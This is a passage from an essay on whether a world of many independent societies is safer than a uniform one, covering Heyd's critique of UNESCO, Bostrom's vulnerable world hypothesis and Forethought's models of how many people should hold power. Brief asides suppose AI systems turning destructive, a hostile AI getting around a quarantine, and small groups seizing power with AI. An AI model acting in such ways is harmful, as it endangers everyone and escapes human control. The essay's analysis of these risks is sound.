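In *Cultural diversity and biodiversity*, the philosopher David Heyd (2010) finds UNESCO's comparison tempting but mostly mistaken. Some of his objections weaken UNESCO's claim much more than they weaken the fragility argument.

He argues that nobody can count cultures without first deciding which differences matter. One supermarket may stock more kinds of soup and another more brands of fewer kinds, and there is no neutral way to decide which offers more variety. People who praise a country as diverse have already judged its differences to be worth having, so they argue in a circle if they then cite that diversity as proof of the country's worth.

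This objection mostly doesn't apply to the fragility argument, because a specific threat determines which differences matter. For southern corn leaf blight, the difference that mattered was the type of cytoplasm, and scientists could establish that most American maize had the same type. Similarly, one could ask how many countries could feed themselves if international shipping stopped for a year, without deciding whose customs are best.

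Researchers can also measure the distance between cultures. *Paradox of Diversity in the Collective Brain*, by Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, describes an index adapted from genetics that compares how common various beliefs and habits are in different groups. Among four herding peoples in Kenya, greater distance on this index predicted less cooperation. But researchers still have to choose which beliefs and habits to include, so Heyd is right about attempts to rank whole societies by their total diversity.

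He also denies that diversity has an optimum level, because the best amount for one purpose may be wrong for another. Variety within a society can help it adapt, while variety between societies matters for humanity as a whole, and increasing the first can reduce the second. If people from everywhere settled everywhere, each country would become more varied internally but more like the others, like the banks that each held a little of every asset.

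But there can be too little diversity even if no amount is ideal. No single number of exits is ideal for all buildings, yet a theatre with only one is dangerous. The fragility argument also doesn't require thousands of cultures. In the earlier example of societies that faced a shared shock, three had nearly all the protection that ten would have.

A third difference is that people partly choose their culture, whereas natural evolution has no foresight. People can reform a culture, as they can an institution, and this reduces the need for variety. But choice can also increase the danger of uniformity, because millions of people can adopt the same idea within a few years, far faster than a gene could spread through a wild population of similar size.

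This objection is stronger against comparisons with forests and meadows than against comparisons with fields. Farmers and breeders chose the Cavendish banana and Texas cytoplasm for sensible reasons, and those choices made the crops uniform. Crops are therefore a better model for human societies than the wild nature UNESCO appealed to.

Heyd's most important objection is that preserving a species and preserving a culture are meant to benefit different things. Environmentalists want pandas to survive as a species, and few care whether a particular panda can go on living as pandas always have. People who defend a culture, by contrast, usually appeal to the interests of its members, and those interests can change. Yiddish newspapers served the first generation of Jewish immigrants from eastern Europe to America, but most of the children grew up reading English and did not miss them.

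If people give up a culture freely, it is hard to say who has lost anything. The philosopher Levy imagines an "assimilation machine" that painlessly turns willing members of a disadvantaged minority into members of the majority culture. They may be better off, yet Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, share Levy's sense that the disappearance of the minority culture would be bad. The fragility argument offers one possible reason, which is that the rest of the world loses a way of life it might have needed one day. But then the loss falls on outsiders, and it is doubtful that the minority had a duty to preserve its culture for them.

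### Societies as holdings in a portfolio

An investor who owns shares in ten companies expects some of them to fail and cares mainly about the total. Someone who reasons the same way about societies would accept the collapse of one to keep the rest safe, even though their survival does not make up for what the people in the collapsed society lose.

Suppose the rest of the world kept one million people isolated, without modern medicine or machinery, so that somebody would still know how to live without either. Each of them might die 20 years earlier as a result, a loss of 20 million years of life in all. Suppose also that their knowledge reduced everyone else's risk of dying in a catastrophe by one in a thousand. With eight billion people in the world, that would save eight million lives on average, or 320 million years of life if each person saved lived another 40 years.

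If only expected loss mattered, the arrangement would be justified. Most people would reject it, because the million never agreed to serve as insurance for everyone else. Unlike seeds in a vault, people also lose something by waiting. Heyd notes that we use the word "reservation" for places that protect threatened species and also for those that preserve declining cultures. The objection is weaker where people choose to live apart and can leave, as adults in some religious communities can, though their children did not choose.

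Some variety also consists of cruelty, since a world in which one country still keeps slaves is more varied than one in which none does. Bouville observes that prisons hold fewer women than men, so locking up more women would make them more diverse. He and Sarkar point out that a population of healthy, wealthy people would become more diverse if some of them fell ill or became poor.

Baum and Owe think diversity is good in itself. They answer the counterexamples of unequal health and wealth by saying that these are differences in amount, whereas people who value diversity usually mean differences in kind. That reply does not cover the counterexample of slavery, because slavery differs in kind from other institutions.

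Their own thought experiment runs into a similar difficulty. They imagine that the universe is about to end and only the contents of one space capsule will survive. They would rather send a cup, a ball and a shoe than three cups, even though nobody would ever see them. But if the capsule had to contain three people in unbearable pain, they would tentatively prefer all three to have the same kind of pain. They conclude that diversity has some value of its own, though perhaps only a little. A value that small could not justify tolerating slavery anywhere.

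Article 4 of UNESCO's Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity forbids anyone to invoke cultural diversity to justify infringing human rights. Countries that respect this limit can still differ in their crops, technologies, religions and forms of government, so they can keep most of the variety that would help after a plague or a failed harvest. But Article 4 is a single moral rule for the whole world. Anyone who accepts it, as most people would, accepts a monoculture in this one respect because the alternatives seem worse. If the list of rights left out something important, every country could leave it out too.

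### Moral errors that look like success

When blight struck the potatoes, everyone could see and smell the rot. A mistaken value is much harder to notice. Schools teach it, courts enforce it and officials use it to measure progress, so a society that shares the error may regard itself as a success. Slaveholding societies were often rich and stable, and many of their free citizens thought them just.

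This difficulty weakens the comparison with crops, because moral failure has no agreed measure. Herodotus, whom the essay on Hanson quotes, wrote almost 2,500 years ago that everyone believes their own customs are the best. In the same passage he says that the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks, who burned their dead, how much he would have to pay them to eat their fathers' bodies instead. They said no amount would be enough. He then asked members of an Indian people who did eat their dead what they would take to burn them, and they were equally horrified. Both groups could see that they disagreed, but they could not work out from the disagreement who was right.

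Without an agreed measure of moral failure, nobody can estimate how often societies fail or how often they fail together. Calculating the benefit of diversification requires both figures. Hanson avoids the problem by counting descendants, but many people do not regard small families as a failure.

Yet the same difficulty makes a uniform world more worrying. Heyd reports an argument by the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, similar to Mill's, that every culture neglects or suppresses some human values. A neighbouring culture can therefore show people what their own leaves out, even if they would never want to join it. In a world with only one culture, a moral error might last even without censorship, because nobody thought to object. Agreement would then seem like a reason for confidence, as it does with AI reviewers that share a blind spot.

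Suppose ten societies each have a 30% chance of misjudging whether some practice is wrong, and they judge independently. If the practice is wrong, the chance that all ten approve of it is about six in a million, compared with 30% for a single world culture. But if the practice is harmless, there is still a 97% chance that at least one of the ten condemns it, so an objection from at least one society is almost no evidence that the practice is wrong.

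The number of dissenters is more informative. On average, seven societies would condemn the practice if it were wrong, and three would if it were harmless. But this assumes that societies are right more often than not, which nobody can check independently. A dissenting society is more useful for its arguments and as a working example of life without the practice.

The history of slavery also suggests that different societies' moral errors are far from independent. Ancient Greece, China and the Americas all had slaves, although the Americas had no known contact with the other two. Their variety did not prevent slavery, probably because many societies had war captives and wanted cheap labour. Abolition later spread partly by force, as the British navy spent decades stopping other countries' slave ships. A dominant power can correct a moral error that independent societies share, but it could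 spread its own error just as effectively.

A single controller's willingness to tolerate moral variety depends on how sure it is of its own values. Baum and Owe note that someone confident in their moral views will tend to see people with other views as pursuing worse ends. A controller that was certain would therefore see little reason to let others live by different values. If it thought it might be wrong, it would have a reason to preserve societies that disagreed with it, even though some of their practices would look like mistakes.

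### What diversity adds and what it costs

People who disagree about basic values can learn from one another, but they find it harder to work together. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call this the "paradox of diversity". They argue that large leaps in innovation usually come from luck or from combining existing ideas, and that people who differ have more ideas to combine. But those people can't combine their ideas without some common language and goals.

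In the paper's simple model of the trade-off, each person has a limited capacity to learn, b, and society needs knowledge in M fields. Someone who studies one field reaches skill b but shares no knowledge with specialists in the others. Someone who studies every field shares some knowledge with everyone but reaches only b/M in each, which is a tenth of the specialist's skill if there are ten fields. Larger populations can support more specialists, so a doctor in New York can concentrate on one part of the kidney, while a small town needs a doctor who can treat almost anything.

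Studies of real groups give mixed results, which depend on the kind of difference.

| | Where diversity seems to help | Where it seems to do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Economies grow faster where people were born in many different countries | Economies grow more slowly where there are many ethnic groups and languages |
| Cities | Productivity is higher where people work in many different professions | Social tension and conflict are greater where there are many ethnic groups and languages |
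| Teams | Teams are more innovative when members differ in education, occupation, personality or values | Differences of race or nationality bring little benefit and sometimes a small loss |

Many of these findings are correlations, and discrimination may account for some of the harm. But experiments have also found harm. Weber and Camerer created small "firms" in a laboratory, each of which developed its own vocabulary, and the differences in language reduced performance when the firms merged. In a forecasting competition, diversity improved the results of larger groups but worsened those of smaller ones.

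The most relevant evidence for the fragility argument concerns change. In a study of firms in 18 industries, those with strong, uniform cultures did worse than more flexible and diverse ones when markets became volatile. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call a society's ability to adapt in this way "cultural evolvability". Like the desert plants whose seeds stay dormant in good years, an evolvable society gives up some present success, because some of its members always follow customs that don't suit current conditions.

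Those members bear the losses from experiments that may later benefit everyone. Within a country, bankruptcy laws and welfare payments can compensate people whose experiments fail, and the paper argues that such redistribution is essential for diversity to benefit everyone. Independent societies have much weaker arrangements for compensating one another. A nation that tries an unusual way of life and collapses may receive some aid, but no fund insures it against failure.

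A controller that tried to make everyone alike might instead create sharply opposed groups. In a model by Michaeli and Spiro, a society that punishes small departures from a norm almost as harshly as large ones gives dissenters no reason to compromise, so some people conform completely and others reject the norm altogether. Survey data on religion fit this prediction, since countries with stronger religious norms have more people at the two extremes.

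The effects of diversity also depend on whether different customs are mixed throughout a population or divided among separate groups. The fragility argument mainly supports having separate groups, because a bad norm can harm one place but not another only if the two places have different norms. But separate groups are more likely to fight. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues cite evidence that conflict is greatest when clustering into groups is moderate. It is lower where nearly everyone is alike and where there are so many groups that none is large enough to dominate.

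Scarcity makes such conflict worse. Researchers in Namibia used a game in which people could pay to destroy another player's money for no gain, and players from dry regions did so more often than players from wetter ones. This weakens the hope that separate societies will rescue one another. A disaster bad enough to require outside help could also leave the survivors short of food and land, and they might fight over what remained instead of sharing it.

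## When one actor's failure can destroy the others

The case for separate societies has so far assumed that when one collapses, the others will still be there to send help. A similar assumption holds for crops and portfolios, since potato blight does not spread to the wheat in the next field and a railway's bankruptcy does not destroy the mines in the same portfolio. For societies, the assumption was fairly safe when armies travelled on foot, but it is less safe when a desperate government can launch nuclear missiles or a careless laboratory can release a plague.

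If one survivor is enough to rebuild civilization, adding independent societies makes total loss less likely, because all of them would have to fail. If one failure is enough to ruin everyone, adding societies makes total loss more likely. This is a weakest-link risk. Suppose each of N actors independently has a chance d per century of causing a disaster that destroys them all. Each avoids doing so with probability 1 − d, and all N avoid it with probability (1 − d)ᴺ, so the chance of ruin is:

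1 − (1 − d)ᴺ

If d is 2%, the chance of ruin is 9.6% with five actors and 64% with 50. A world can face both this danger and separate collapses, so the table combines the 2% risk with the earlier example, in which each society has a 10% chance of collapsing without harming the others. The 2% also applies to a lone society, since it could destroy itself.

| Number of societies | All collapse separately | One destroys all | Total loss from either cause |
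|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.9% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 50 | almost zero | 64% | 64% |

The safest number is two. A second society removes most of the risk of separate collapse, while each additional one adds almost no protection and raises the weakest-link risk by nearly two percentage points. The safest number would rise to three if d were 0.1%, and to four if it were 0.01%. A small weakest-link risk is therefore enough to make a world of many societies more dangerous than a world of a few.

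Weakest-link risk also reverses the usual advice to diversify. If five independent AI systems each have a 2% chance of turning destructive, and any one of them could ruin everyone, the total risk is 9.6%. If the five are exact copies that would all turn destructive or all behave well, the risk is 2%. Plant breeders want varieties that fail at different times, but when a single failure can ruin everyone, each new variety adds to the risk.

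The earlier example of nine regions with separate advisers changes in the same way. If one region's adoption of the disastrous technology also ruined the other eight, all nine would be lost whenever at least one adviser made the mistake, which happens in 61% of cases. A controller that followed the majority of the advisers would still approve the technology in only about one case in 1,100, so it is now several hundred times safer than the separate regions.

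### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the strongest case that independence itself can be dangerous. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom thinks this difficulty was luck, since nobody chose to make the bomb hard to build.

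According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and no authority can reliably solve the gravest problems between states. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Because that is well short of total loss, the hypothesis could be true even if a divided world would recover from such disasters.

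The weakest-link formula fits one of Bostrom's examples especially well, a pathogen that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that would kill billions after a single release. Other vulnerabilities work differently. For example, two nuclear powers might each have strong reasons to strike first, or billions of people might each do a little damage to the climate. A world authority could forbid the strikes and limit the climate damage. It would help less against an experiment with a hidden flaw that destroys the planet, because Bostrom defines such cases as ones where even well-coordinated actors would go ahead.

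One actor can destroy the others without intending to. If many well-meaning researchers can each decide whether to publish a dangerous design, one of them will probably misjudge the risk and publish it. Bostrom calls this the "unilateralist's curse".

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of malicious people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization, because a future weapon might let one person kill a million people or everyone. Suppose the number needed could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range, which contains about ten doublings. If it is equally likely to fall in any of them, halving the number of attackers would prevent disaster in only about one case in ten.

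The danger grows with the number of people who could cause it. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applies the weakest-link formula year by year. If E actors each have a yearly probability P of ending civilization, the chance that it survives y years is (1 − P)ᴱʸ, and the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. For nuclear weapons, he puts E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For biotechnology, he counted roughly 180,000 people who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one in 100 million chance per year of ending civilization, the median survival time would be about 385 years, falling to 39 years if the chance were one in ten million.

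These figures are alarming mainly because of their assumptions. Sotos uses the authors as a stand-in for people who could exploit a technique that nobody has yet described, and he assumes that the weapon never fails. Writing five papers on genetics is far easier than making and spreading a civilization-ending pathogen. He also notes that better defences would lower E, because fewer people could then do enough damage, though he expects defence to lag behind attack.

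Actors also differ in how dangerous they are. An appendix to *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) extends the formula to cover this by multiplying together the survival chances of each group. If a thousand careful laboratories each have a one in a million chance of causing the disaster in a given year, together they add about 0.1% of risk, the same as one reckless laboratory with a one in a thousand chance. Finding the reckless laboratory would therefore halve the risk, which is a reason to favour inspections over generally reducing the number of laboratories.

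Rivalry can raise d as well as N. Jebari and Adler (2025) argue in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* that great powers create extinction risks by competing, even when they never go to war. The Soviet Union had proposed eradicating smallpox, but it also built a weapons programme that could produce up to 90 tons of the virus, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax spores. Jebari and Adler think a world system of governance would reduce such dangers by making war and arms races less likely and cooperation easier. That term covers everything from a voluntary union of states to a world state with a monopoly of force, so their argument supports a single controller only if the looser arrangements would not work.

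### The risk from the authority itself

Bostrom thinks a general defence against black balls would need both extremely effective policing and strong global governance. As an example of such policing, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that software monitors for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He claims that the hypothesis gives us one reason to want such powers, and that this reason is about as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He leaves open whether it outweighs the reasons against them, though critics often treat the tag as his recommendation.

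He also states the main reply himself, which is the same as his earlier worry about a singleton that goes bad. Global governance could create a world order with a "single point of failure". Other critics add that such a government would want to keep its powers, so it might suppress useful inventions that threatened its position and develop dangerous weapons to stay ahead of its subjects. A government able to prevent a disaster may also choose not to, as in 1959, when the Chinese government could have left more grain in the villages but did not.

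An authority that removed the whole weakest-link risk would reduce the chance of ruin only if its own chance of causing ruin were lower than the risk it removed. With five actors and a d of 2%, its chance would have to be below 9.6%, which is a demanding standard for a government with no rivals. With 50 actors, it would only have to be below 64%. So the case for a world authority is weak while a few governments control the most destructive weapons, and becomes much stronger if thousands of people could make them. Comparing only the chance of ruin also understates the danger of such an authority, because it leaves out the risk of lock-in.

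It is hard to know in advance whether the world is vulnerable in this way. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, contrasts a vulnerable world with a "friendly world", in which cheap and easy recipes for catastrophe are extremely unlikely to turn up. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains in a thin protective coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, and its inhabitants would think it absurd that a spark and a little oxygen could burn up everything. Once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could start such a fire. Nielsen has not checked the chemistry in detail, but the example shows why a good safety record is weak evidence about future inventions. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to small groups, and warns against relying too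 heavily on governance.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that a world government would care enough about extinction to make much difference. The United States already has an interest in protecting its own citizens, who are about 4% of humanity, so a world government would have only about 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction. Jebari and Adler reply that most of the benefit would come from ending arms races, which does not require the government to be more concerned about extinction. Their reply works well for weapons built out of fear of other states, but not for a lone attacker with a home-made pathogen, who is not competing with anyone.

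### How many people should hold power?

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) tries to estimate the best number of powerholders, the people who share control over the long-term future. Its models measure how good that future would be, not only whether humanity survives. They are based on the premise, from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value unless people made a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcomes. If so, a few people with the right aims could matter enormously.

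The main model has three types of people. "Bodhisattvas", named after the Buddhist figures who work for the good of all beings, have the correct values and want to use as many resources as possible to promote them. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched. "Easygoers" want a pleasant life nearby and care little about distant galaxies. In an auction of space resources, the easygoers bid for the nearest ones, while bodhisattvas and rivals buy the rest cheaply. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future has B/(B + R) of its possible value.

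With few powerholders, there is probably no bodhisattva among them, and each additional person is another chance of getting one. With many, the bodhisattvas' expected share settles at p/(p + q), where p is the proportion of bodhisattvas in the population and q the proportion of rivals. For N people drawn at random, the expected value is:

p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ]

Now add "destroyers", any one of whom reduces the value to zero. If r is their proportion in the population, the expected value becomes:

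p/(p + q) × [(1 − r)ᴺ − (1 − p − q − r)ᴺ]

The table uses the essay's example of one bodhisattva and one rival per 10,000 people, and then adds one destroyer per 100,000.

| Powerholders | Expected share of possible value, no destroyers | With destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.002% |

With these proportions, the best number is about 15,000. If destroyers were a hundred times rarer, it would rise only to about 38,000. The best number depends much more on how common the right values are than on how rare destroyers are. If one person in a hundred were a bodhisattva and one in a hundred a rival, with destroyers still at one in 100,000, it would be about 380.

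Forethought does not know any of these proportions. Its estimate for bodhisattvas multiplies three guesses, about strong commitment to doing good, a sound way of reflecting and the right starting intuitions. The result ranges from one person in four to one in a million. Because the range is so wide, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders adds roughly the same amount to the chance of including at least one bodhisattva, until the gains level off between 100,000 and a million. The author calls the proportion of destroyers, between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million, "a wild guess". Including destroyers lowers the best number of powerholders to about 10,000. The author gives them less weight than the other types because the others would probably see the danger and stop any one person from destroying everything.

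Another model concerns "moral public goods", which everyone values a little but nobody would pay for alone. Suppose people value a dollar spent on such a good only a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on their private aims. One person has no reason to pay. But if a thousand people agree to pay a dollar each, each gets a thousand dollars' worth of the good, which they value as much as the dollar they gave up. With any more people, the deal is worthwhile. If people value the good only a millionth as much, the deal needs a million people. Forethought thinks weaker preferences are less plausible, so in this model too, the benefit of adding powerholders levels off at about a million.

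Diversity may also help people improve their values. A dictator surrounded by flatterers, human or artificial, may never hear a serious objection, whereas powerholders who disagree can challenge one another as equals. Forethought expects most of this gain to come from increasing the number of powerholders from one to between 10 and 100, provided they talk to each other. Increasing the number to about 10,000 may bring some further gain, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who champions a rare but important moral insight, or who has AI systems search every known set of values for one.

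Together, these considerations give the essay's range of about 10,000 to 1,000,000 powerholders. The author treats this range as rough and thinks the best number is probably higher, because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the bad ways people tend to acquire it. The models also assume that powerholders differ as much as two people chosen at random, which would be badly wrong after a coup. A hundred employees of one AI company might hold barely more varied views than a handful of strangers.

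The essay concludes that preventing small groups from seizing power with AI is more important than preventing more diffuse concentrations, such as rising inequality of wealth. This result is stronger than the range itself, because in most of the models nearly all the value is missing when only a few people rule. But it isn't an argument for many independent states, since a million powerholders could share control of a single world republic, which Bostrom would still call a singleton. The auction model even seems to need something like a singleton, because somebody has to enforce the sales.

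### Partial separation

Societies can stay mostly independent while accepting common rules for the few weakest-link risks, such as engineered plagues and nuclear war, where one society's failure can destroy the others. They can also keep their connections loose enough that a disaster in one place does not spread. Variety is still the best way to deal with ordinary failures, as it is with crop failures.

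Suppose there are 50 societies, each with the 2% risk per century. If barriers such as quarantine stop nine out of ten disasters from spreading, the risk of general ruin falls from 64% to 9.5%, about the same as for five societies without barriers. If common rules also prevent nine out of ten disasters from starting, the risk falls to 1.0%. The effects of the two protections multiply as long as the causes that defeat one do not also defeat the other.

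Bostrom suggests several rules of this limited kind, although he thinks they would cover only some of the dangers. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody needed their own synthesis machine. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens could check the backgrounds of their staff. Funders could favour protective work, such as disease monitoring and better air filters, over work that makes weapons easier to build. None of these measures requires a common religion, economic system or form of government. Even his argument for stronger global governance covers only problems that would devastate civilization if they went unsolved.

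Jebari and Adler describe a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons, proposed by the political scientist Daniel Deudney. States would slow down and separate the means of destruction, and several independent authorities would have to agree before anyone could use them. No world state would hold the weapons. Nielsen hopes for "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it could detect catastrophic threats while protecting privacy and other freedoms. He has no design for it, but notes that existing surveillance agencies rarely face much outside oversight, so there may be easy improvements.

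Separation is expensive because regions that must be able to close their borders need their own food, medicines and spare parts, and they give up some of the gains from trade. Loose links also slow down rescue. The butterflies in the modularity proposal need a route to the empty meadow, and a quarantine strict enough to keep out every infection would also keep out many doctors. Under the common rules, a researcher who must wait for permission to order DNA may take longer to find a vaccine.

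Barriers can't stop some threats. Soot from a large nuclear war would darken the sky over countries that took no part in it, and a hostile AI system could look for ways around a quarantine. Distance may be the only protection against some of these threats. Sotos treats settlements on different planets as separate civilizations because one attack would not necessarily destroy them all, but he expects societies to develop dangerous biotechnology long before they can spread to other worlds.

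Common rules also work only if everyone with the dangerous capability obeys them. In the example of 50 societies, if 49 reduced their risk to zero and one refused to join, the remaining risk would be 2%. If that one society were reckless and had a risk of 20%, the world's risk would be 20%. The political scientist John Mearsheimer doubts that powerful states would submit to such rules, because he thinks they use international institutions to pursue their own interests. People also have to identify the dangers before they can write rules against them. Bostrom warns that someone could misuse a discovery within hours, while a treaty can take decades.

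The hardest problem is keeping the common authority small. Inspecting a few enrichment plants requires modest powers, and states already accept inspections of that kind. If anyone could make a dangerous pathogen in a kitchen, inspectors would need access to every kitchen and the power to overrule any government that kept them out. An authority with those powers could control much else, whatever its treaty allowed. Partial separation is therefore most practical while dangerous technologies still require rare materials or large laboratories. Better defences, such as vaccines ready within days, would keep it practical for longer.
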